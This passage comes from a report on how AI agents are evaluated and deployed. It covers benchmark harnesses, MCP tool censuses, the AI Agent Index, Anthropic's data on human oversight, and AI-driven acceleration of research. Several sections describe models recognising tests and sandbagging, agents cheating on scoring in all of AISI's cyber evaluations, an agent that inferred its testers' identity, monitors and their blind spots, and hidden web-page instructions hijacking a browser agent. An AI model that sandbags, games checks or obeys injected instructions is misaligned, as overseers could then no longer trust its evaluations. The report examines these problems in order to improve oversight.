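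Both scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other models, because ARC Prize runs them all the same way. The higher one is closer to what a skilled developer could achieve with Astra. If a government had planned to act when any model passed 80%, whether it acted would have depended on which harness its rule specified, and the rule might not have specified one.

Harnesses also affected results in AISI's tests. After the institute spent two weeks improving one for cyber tasks, the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved harness, reaching a 25% success rate took only about 13% as many tokens.

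A limit on tokens can have a similar effect. AISI caps them at 2.5 million per task when it estimates time horizons for cyber work. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under that cap, and all six without it. AISI keeps the cap because removing it would push success rates too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap makes models easier to compare over time, but AISI acknowledges that capped results understate what they can do.

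### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A model that suspects a test might follow the rules more closely, or it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A government could then approve a model because of behaviour that disappears after release.

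AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests for sandbagging. It found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The search could find only what the models wrote down, and AISI accepts that some may have sandbagged undetected. In an experiment where AISI told models to sandbag, the monitor became less accurate as tasks grew harder.

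Tests are also difficult to disguise. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment that put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

This problem makes failures harder to interpret than successes. A model that took over Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 must have been able to do so under those conditions, whatever it believed about the test. A model that fails may be unable to do the task or unwilling to show that it can. For the same reason, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than a successful attack is of danger.

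### What better tests can and cannot repair

In October 2025 more than 40 experts from government, universities, civil society and industry met at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, to discuss how to evaluate agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussion in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*. One of its main conclusions was that a single accuracy score is not enough to judge an agent's reliability, because the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next. They compared the state of the field to the Wright brothers' first flights, which were impressive demonstrations but far from a dependable airline.

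Repeated runs help show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. As METR's results for GPT-5 showed, an agent may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. If an invoice agent with a 60% success rate behaves this way, the firm can find out which invoices cause trouble and give those to a clerk. If it instead has a 60% chance of success on every invoice, it would get a given invoice right ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time, and nobody could predict which payments would go wrong. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench therefore introduced a stricter score, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task.

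More runs do not make up for a shortage of tasks. AISI calculates the standard error of a score (a measure of its uncertainty) by dividing the standard deviation of the success rates on individual tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. If that standard deviation is 40 percentage points, the standard error is 4 points with 100 tasks and about 16 with six. Running each of the six tasks a hundred times would not increase the number of tasks. Repeated runs also do not correct a mistake in the test. A correct solution to a faulty SWE-bench problem will fail on every attempt, and the configuration error in Zero Energy affected every run.

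A fixed harness is the right choice for tracking a trend but less suitable for estimating the worst a model could do, because an attacker can choose a better harness and spend more on tokens. A government that cares about both needs two measurements, one under fixed conditions and one in which testers try to get the best performance they can from the model.

Held-out tasks, which developers have not seen, prevent models from scoring well by memorising answers, and fresh tasks can do so too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark. The technology company noze reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months. The gap suggests that the original score overstated the model's ability to deal with new problems, but the recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit. The two scores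 alone cannot separate these effects.

Secrecy also makes errors in a test harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because its problems were public. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, for good reason, so few outsiders can check them for errors. Agents can also still exploit weaknesses in the scoring of held-out tasks, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

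Even a careful test with many private tasks may not predict how an agent will behave in a particular workplace. Tabassi and colleagues recommend field tests, such as controlled pilots with real users, followed by monitoring after release. A pilot of the invoice agent would include the firm's own suppliers, its unusual contracts and the clerks who deal with the agent's mistakes. However, the pilot would take months, and its results would apply mainly to that firm. Tabassi and colleagues also warn that the cost of such tests limits who can run them.

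## What do published tools and products show about what agents are built to do?

Benchmarks show what an agent can do with the tools a tester gives it. Outside tests, developers choose the tools, and many of their choices are public. A developer who writes an MCP server usually wants other people's agents to connect to it, so they post it on a site such as GitHub with a description of each tool. Researchers can collect these descriptions automatically.

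Stein's census for AISI, published in March 2026, found a rapid shift from tools that read information to tools that act. *Automation's Early Footprint*, published in September 2026 by the AI developer Cohere, covers about four times as many tools and found that only 2.6% of them perform a whole task from a standard list of what people do at work. The two findings are compatible because the studies used the same kind of data to answer different questions.

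### How the census works

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, GitHub's form of bookmark. He added servers from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. This gave 73,338 candidates. After he removed duplicates, projects without clearly defined tools, and entries that a language model judged not to be real servers, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools.

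Such heavy pruning seems necessary. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 8,656 of 17,630 entries in public directories were valid. The rest were abandoned, empty or otherwise unusable, so a raw count of listings can be twice the number of working projects.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then processed each description and classified the tool as perception, reasoning or action. It also labelled whether the server gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's booking system, or an open one, such as the whole web. Stein calls tools for open environments general-purpose.

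To find out what work the tools support, Stein used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations as lists of tasks. It has 18,796 task descriptions, too many for the model to process at once, so the model matched each tool to a task in three steps. It picked one of 12 broad areas, then one of about 33 groups within that area, then the best match among about 47 tasks in that group. For example, the model might place a tool that reads invoices in business and finance, then in a group of bookkeeping tasks, and then match it to one of those tasks.

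Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, 74% to 78% of the broad areas, and 72% of the generality labels. Claude's matches to single tasks are less reliable. When GPT-5 repeated the exercise, it agreed with Claude less than 70% of the time at the finer levels, so Stein bases his results on the broad areas.

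By this count, public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. The early figure is approximate because Stein read each server's description only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, and dated all its tools to the server's creation. A tool added in August to a server created in January therefore counts as a January tool, and the count omits servers deleted before October.

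### From reading to acting

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, two registries that developers install code from. The table shows how much downloaded tools differ from published ones.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
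| Action | Clicking and typing on a computer | 36% | 65% |

Most published tools only read or analyse, but tools that act get most of the downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. It rose even more among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists' experiments cannot explain the shift.

The starting share is less certain than the final one, though the share more than doubled from either published starting figure. The paper gives 27%, a blog post by Stein on AISI's site gives 24%, and neither explains the difference. The blog post also has slightly different figures for AI-assisted tools, so it may draw on an earlier version of the data. Downloads were few in the first months (80,000 in January 2025, against 14 million in February 2026), so a small correction could have moved the share by several points.

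Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, even though their share of published servers stayed at about 21%. Of the general-purpose downloads, 94% were of servers that let an agent act.

O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* also finds browser tools prominent among the most popular servers on GitHub, with 61,000 stars for Browser Use and 18,425 for Playwright MCP. Many services offer no usable connection for software, but a browser works on any site that a person can use. Where a direct connection exists, a single request would return at once what an agent using a browser may have to read several pages to find.

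A few products dominate these figures. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, an average of about 6% each. If the model mislabelled one of them, that error could explain much of the nine-point rise in general-purpose tools. The rise in action tools is less likely to come from mislabelling, because it is much larger and clicking on a web page is clearly an action. But it may reflect the success of a handful of browser and computer tools more than a change across thousands of developers.

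Download records also cover whole servers rather than individual tools, and Stein assumes that each installation means one use of every tool on the server. If a mail server has one tool for reading messages and four for sending, moving, labelling and deleting them, a user who only reads mail adds one use to perception and four to action. The 65% therefore describes the tools available to agents, and action's share of their actual use could be quite different.

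It is also hard to tell how much harm these actions could cause. Stein rates the stakes of a tool by the occupation it supports, using a survey in which American workers described how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputation. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, because of trading and payment tools. But an occupation's rating is a poor guide to the stakes of a single tool. Medical tools, for example, support a high-stakes occupation, but those Stein found process images and do not authorise prescriptions. A file-editing tool gets the same rating whether it edits a shopping list or a hospital's patient database.

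### What a download counts

Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of published tools and 90% of downloads, while business management, finance and customer service account for 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Stein concludes that agents are mainly speeding up technical work for now. That is probably right, although downloads exaggerate the imbalance.

One reason is that many downloads are automatic. A typical download in the data occurs when someone adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software. A firm that creates a new machine for every job could generate thousands of downloads a month after deciding once to use a tool, while a firm that keeps a copy on its own network could use the tool just as often but download it only once. Programmers are more likely than accountants to work with temporary machines, so automatic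 downloads probably inflate software's share.

Other measures suggest the same. Smithery counts use of the servers it offers, including remote ones that need no download, and about 80% of that use is for IT. In early 2025, IT accounted for 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. This is only a loose comparison, because chatbot conversations are not agent use, but software's lead is smaller in measures further removed from developers' own channels. Stein cautions that downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones firms use routinely.

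The spread of general-purpose tools also makes it harder to tell which sector a tool serves. The firm with the invoice agent could let it log in to the bank's website through a browser, as a clerk would. The census would record another download of a browser tool, but not its use in finance.

Stein suggests tracking skills instead, which are published instructions for combining tools in a particular workflow. A skill for reconciling invoices would reveal the task even if the only tool it needed were a browser. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) does this by comparing skills on GitHub with 17,951 O\*NET tasks in 748 occupations. It weights each task by how important workers say it is to their job, so a skill covering an accountant's central duties counts more than one covering an occasional chore. However, published skills, like published tools, may be little used.

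### Tools that AI helped to write

Stein also estimated how many servers developers had built with AI assistance. He counted a server as AI-assisted if its project history contained at least one sign of AI use, such as a coding agent named as co-author, a coding agent's settings file, changes from a known AI account, or a mention of an AI tool. The share of new servers with such a sign in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code was the most likely assistant for 69% of all servers with signs of AI help.

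The direction of this trend is convincing, but the exact share is not. A developer who copies code from a chatbot leaves no sign, while one who mentions an AI tool may have had little help from it. Stein compared his method with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 197 projects. The two methods agreed on only 53% of them, and Stein's caught 28% of those whose documentation Pangram classed as AI-written. These results suggest that AI helps with many projects in ways that Stein's method misses. They don't give an error rate, though, because people may write the code themselves and leave the documentation to AI, or the reverse.

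AI assistance also makes a count of published tools harder to interpret. When a server took days to write, someone had to think it was worth the effort. If a coding agent can write one in minutes, the number of servers may grow without comparable growth in demand. The count could also fall, because Stein notes that agents may come to write the tools they need on the spot and never publish them. His method would then stop being useful, and a government that saw fewer new public tools could wrongly conclude that interest in agents was fading.

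### Cohere's whole-task test

Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories in May 2026. This is almost four times Stein's total from three months earlier, but growth cannot explain most of the difference. Cohere used more directories, and Stein left out GitHub projects without a star.

For each tool, Cohere found the closest O\*NET task and asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task. A tool does not count if it only informs a worker or handles a single step of a process that a person still co-ordinates. About 18,000 tools passed, which gives the 2.6% figure.

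The invoice agent shows why this result looks so different from Stein's. Suppose a bookkeeper's recorded task is to check invoices and pay them. The agent uses one tool to read the invoice, another to find the purchase order, and a third to instruct the bank. Stein's method would assign all three to business and finance, because it looks for the best match and nearly every tool has one. Cohere's would match none of them to the task, because no single tool does all of it. Yet an agent with all three tools could do the whole task. The 2.6% figure covers only single tools, while agents are useful mainly because they combine tools.

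The tools that failed support this reading. Cohere grouped those that describe some kind of work into 1,136 categories. In 693 of these, the tools do familiar work in smaller pieces than O\*NET records, and in about 400 more they bundle several recorded tasks, such as collecting, organising and analysing meeting transcripts. Only 35 categories had no plausible counterpart in O\*NET, and most of those covered work that agents create, such as judging whether another agent can be trusted. A hand-labelled sample of 120 categories gave a similar result. Many other tools exist only to keep agents running, for example by managing their sessions or identities.

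The wording of O\*NET's tasks also affects how many tools match. More than a thousand tools matched a graphic designer's task of using computer software to generate new images. That description is broad enough to match almost any image generator. If O\*NET had split the task into five, many of the same tools would not have matched. Stein's looser method found at least one tool for 2,060 tasks, while Cohere found one for 1,380, even though its collection was much larger.

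Cohere calls the 2.6% a floor because companies build tools for their own systems and never publish them. If the model judged the tools correctly, the number that perform a whole task is at least as high as Cohere counted. The percentage could be lower, though, because private tools would also add to the total. It would rise only if private tools perform whole tasks more often than public ones. They might, because Cohere expects many of them to handle back-office work of the kind that O\*NET describes, but nobody outside the companies can check.

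Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* notes that Zapier, a company that connects business software, advertises 30,000 tools for 7,000 services. A count of public MCP listings could easily miss part of such a catalogue.

Of the 923 occupations in Cohere's data, 419 had no tools, which suggests that few developers are building specialised public tools for these jobs. Cohere's inference that nobody is building anything yet for a great many jobs is too strong. A funeral director, for example, can have an agent answer mail and order flowers through a browser even if no public tool mentions a funeral director's work.

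Cohere also compared its results with predictions by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Across 178 occupations, predicted exposure and the coverage of tools had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. The predictions therefore account for about 29% of the variation in coverage. Cohere considers this strong for two measures built on entirely different evidence, but some agreement was likely because both use O\*NET's task descriptions and favour work that people do on computers. The analysis includes only occupations with enough matched tools, so it cannot show whether the predictions identify the occupations that have none.

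The predictions did not show which tasks within an occupation the tools would match. Cohere found that tools in computing and healthcare tended to match the more specialised tasks, while those in law, production and sales matched more routine ones. If people handed the matched tasks to agents, this could affect wages, because a job that loses its routine work may come to demand more expertise, and one that loses its specialised work may demand less. However, the data cannot show whether people do hand over these tasks, and the healthcare result covers only five occupations.

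Cohere could also compare the tools for 65 occupations with a survey of workers and experts. Developers tended to build tools for tasks that experts thought AI could do, whether or not workers wanted those tasks automated. A tool count is therefore a better sign of what developers consider feasible than of demand.

### Thirty agent products

Most people will encounter agents as finished products, and a list of tools does not show who sells those products or what controls they have. The 2025 AI Agent Index documents 30 such products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Each had to meet the four criteria for agency described earlier and be usable without programming skills. Staufer and colleagues also required at least one sign of importance: at least 10,000 online searches, at least 20,000 GitHub stars, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry bodies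 or had signed certain safety commitments.

Of the 30 products in the Index, 12 are marketed for research and synthesizing information, 11 for automating business processes such as sales or support, and 7 for operating websites and other software to do tasks such as filling in forms or booking. Software development is much less prominent here than in the tool counts because the Index leaves out coding-only products and counts each product once, however many people use it. The Index is a reference work on prominent products, and its percentages do not describe agents in general.

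For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields, including the company behind it, the underlying model, the approvals it requires and the tests it has undergone. They used public information and did not test the products. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of these gaps, 135 are among the 240 fields on safety. The table shows how the gaps vary by type of product, and gives autonomy on the five-level scale introduced earlier.

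| Type of product | Number | Usual level of autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, such as ChatGPT Agent or Claude Code | 12 | 1 to 3, higher in some modes | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser, such as Perplexity's Comet | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio | 13 | 1 to 2 during set-up, 3 to 5 once running | 69 of 104 (66%) |

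Browser and enterprise products, which can run with little human involvement, thus have larger gaps than chat products, although five browser products are too few to establish a pattern. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. According to Staufer and colleagues, Comet proceeds on its own once the user has made a request. They found no safety evaluation specific to Comet. Security researchers had shown in 2025 that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands.

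Only four products had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. *The AI Agent Index* counts 13 products at what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, so most of those lacked one too.

The 135 gaps measure disclosure, and a company with an empty field may still have tested its product. Staufer and colleagues use "none found" where they found no public information and "none" where they could confirm that something was absent. A company may keep its test results private or share them only with customers. Business software firms also tend to publish data security certificates, which many buyers require, instead of results on how an agent behaves. A regulator could use the gaps to decide which companies to question first, but they would be a poor basis for ranking products by safety.

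The Index also helps show how much the tool counts miss. Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, but their developers often promote their own connectors over public servers. The other ten may use many tools that neither Stein nor Cohere could have found.

Websites also can't easily fill the gap by counting the agents that visit them. Only seven of the 30 products publish stable identifiers that let a site recognise their traffic, and six send traffic that appears to come from an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. If the invoice agent ran on one of those six, its visits would probably look like a clerk's in the bank's server logs.

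## How much do people let agents do on their own?

Outsiders can rarely see how much freedom people give their agents, because the company that runs the model keeps the records. Anthropic's February 2026 study, which analysed the company's own records, is one of the few detailed accounts of how people supervise agents.

The study has two sources. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. The sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot link the calls that belong to one job, so it has to judge each call separately. The other is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see when the user approves or interrupts something. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, so the evidence on how they supervise an entire job comes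 mainly from programming.

Claude classified much of this material, for instance by judging whether a person was involved in a tool call. Anthropic checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could, but its privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' records. If Claude made the same mistake consistently, the researchers might not have noticed.

### How long agents run

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed during the study. Only the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then falling somewhat.

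Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays. If the holidays explain the fall, they may also explain part of the rise, which peaked in early January. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the rise was limited to at most about one turn in a hundred.

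Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* offers an outside comparison, based on Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's analytics software. In the spring of 2026, the median run lasted one minute, the shortest length its method can record, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Agents were idle for some of that time. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, so a long run may mean that a company's build system is slow. Another ran a check every ten minutes that produced nothing.

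Jellyfish also found that 83% of the longest turns had little supervision (a person was active for at most 30% of the time), compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Part of this gap arises because supervision is measured as a share of the turn's length. Two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn but about 2% of a 94-minute one, even if the user pays equal attention to both.

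### Approvals and interruptions

According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of them, and the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people shifting from checking each step to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong.

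That may be right, but the heaviest users are unusual. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who use Claude that much may have trusted it more from the start. Testing whether experience changes people's behavior would require comparing the same users' early and late sessions.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to request approval (11%). Anthropic considers these stops a form of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

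### Eight thousand irreversible actions

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example of one is sending an email to a customer.

Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in a sample of 998,481 calls, and the total across all of Anthropic's traffic must be larger. Some may have been simulations or security tests, which Anthropic often cannot distinguish from real use. A regulator would also want to know what these actions were, since a misdirected email and a misdirected payment do very different amounts of damage.

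Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement upper bounds. When its researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, the "nobody involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when it didn't. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore appeared to have nobody involved. The 80% figure includes automatic safeguards, and Anthropic calls it an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. The true share of irreversible actions could be higher than 0.8%, since Anthropic does not describe that figure as an upper bound. The estimates may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

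People were less involved in harder work. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A person can easily approve one edit, but writing a compiler takes too many steps for someone to approve each one.

Claude also scored the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 and 7.7. Few groups scored high on both, and many of the riskiest looked like security tests. The scores are useful for comparing actions but have no fixed meaning. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups with too few customers, so a dangerous use by a handful of people would not appear.

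### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This matters to governments because, if it is true, agents could start working much more independently just because users changed their settings, without any new model being released.

METR puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code last 42 minutes. Anthropic treats this gap as one sign of overhang, though it warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would need only about 42 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, which would leave no gap. It is also sensible for a firm to keep an agent on shorter tasks if the agent fails half of the long ones.

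Anthropic also points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users were gradually giving existing models more to do. But Claude Code was quickly gaining new users and Anthropic was improving the software daily, and either change could have hidden the effect of a new model. Jellyfish's data do show a jump with Claude Opus 4.7, whose longest turns went above 150 minutes when companies first adopted it, then settled near 90, within the range of the previous model. The jump may only reflect users trying out the new model on long jobs.

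The remaining evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also released better models during those months, which would explain both changes whether or not the earlier models had any unused ability.

The overhang is plausible, particularly for new users who approve every harmless edit, but Anthropic has not measured it. A fairer test would randomly assign users to work with or without automatic approval, on the same jobs and with the same model. If the group with automatic approval did as well with far less supervision, the difference in supervision would measure the overhang.

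### Who makes the decisions?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes the decisions in a session, which running time does not show. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

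A typical session has about four turns, and each prompt leads to around ten actions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. By this measure, programmers still mostly set the goal, even when the agent runs for a long time without them.

Claude also does more for people who know the subject. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and an expert's to 12, which is 140% more. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in what the two groups attempt. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added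 only 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41%.

Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic counts a success as verified only when there is firm evidence, such as passing tests, so a session without it hasn't necessarily failed. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice.

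The study also shows a change in what people delegate. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in a live system can affect customers immediately. The study excludes non-interactive sessions, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Nobody is at the keyboard to interrupt these sessions, so the study misses the most autonomous use of Claude Code.

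### Should a person approve every action?

Anthropic advises governments against requiring human approval of every action an agent takes, which it says would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer that they focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, and a rule that slowed them down would make them less valuable, but its argument has some merit. A typical session of four turns with ten actions each would need about 40 approvals, and few people would read all of them carefully.

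The case for approval is that monitoring may not catch much. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). None of the five leading reasons was that Claude was about to do harm, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Monitoring also takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review. Programmers can also often undo a bad edit, but the money from a fraudulent payment may be unrecoverable even if a clerk notices it an hour later.

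A narrower rule would require approval only for irreversible actions. If Anthropic's 0.8% is about right, this would stop an agent once every 125 actions on average, although the software would have to recognise those actions reliably. Routine checks do not need a person. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's own research and engineering agents before it takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Some of these were presumably false alarms, and the figure excludes harmful actions that the monitor missed.

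### Agents in AI research

AI companies now use agents to develop new models. If agents speed that work up, governments will have less time to respond to each new capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can reveal such a speedup.

The table gives four such measures. The first is from Raj. The code figures are from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The figures for agent hours are from Wilmers and colleagues. The last measure is from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, discussed in the section on time horizons.

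| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic's code | Share that Claude wrote | 80% in June 2026, over 90% in September |
| Anthropic's agent hours | Hours worked by agents that employees direct interactively, compared with employees' own hours | 6 to 1 by August 2026 |
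| OpenAI's unaided tasks | Share of research tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed on their own | 13% in March 2026, 35% in October |

The R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic placed none at AL5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes Claude as collaborating on about 90% of the work, but that figure includes the 26% that it leads.

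Anthropic rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages, and calls the index a prototype, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If much of the work was just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work across that line.

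The share of code is easier to count but is a weaker measure of research, because a trivial script counts the same as a new training method. Rai reports that code contributed per engineer reached more than 45 times its 2024 level. The Next Web reports that reviewing code had by then become the constraint, and much of the extra code may therefore not have sped up research. The latest code figures come from documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company has reason to be accurate but also to present its product as indispensable.

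Agent hours have a similar weakness. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the 6 to 1 ratio includes that waiting, agents actively worked about 1.2 hours for every hour an employee worked.

OpenAI's measure comes closest to showing whether an agent can do research alone, but OpenAI chose the tasks, estimated how long each would take a person, and decided which ones the agents had completed. The company is also trying to meet its own target of building an AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders cannot recalculate any of the four measures because they cannot see the underlying records.

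The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, rather than only asking how much of the work Claude did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's main estimate, that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

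The interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and agents may be improving fastest at those tasks.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave a far higher estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be right, because speeding up part of a project speeds up the whole by less. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go about 1.8 times as fast. But people are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of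 their work, and METR doubted even those figures. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. It could say where Anthropic had removed information, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration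 that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A government that had relied on the public report would have underestimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

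## How many firms, workers and public bodies use agents?

Anthropic's records cover only people who already use Claude. To find out what share of firms use agents, a survey has to include firms that don't. The statistical offices of the United States and the European Union have suitable samples, but they ask about AI in general. Consultancies and software companies ask about agents, though they mostly survey people who are more likely than average to use them. The published figures range from about a fifth to over four-fifths, and none is a good estimate of the share of organisations that use agents.

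### What official surveys count

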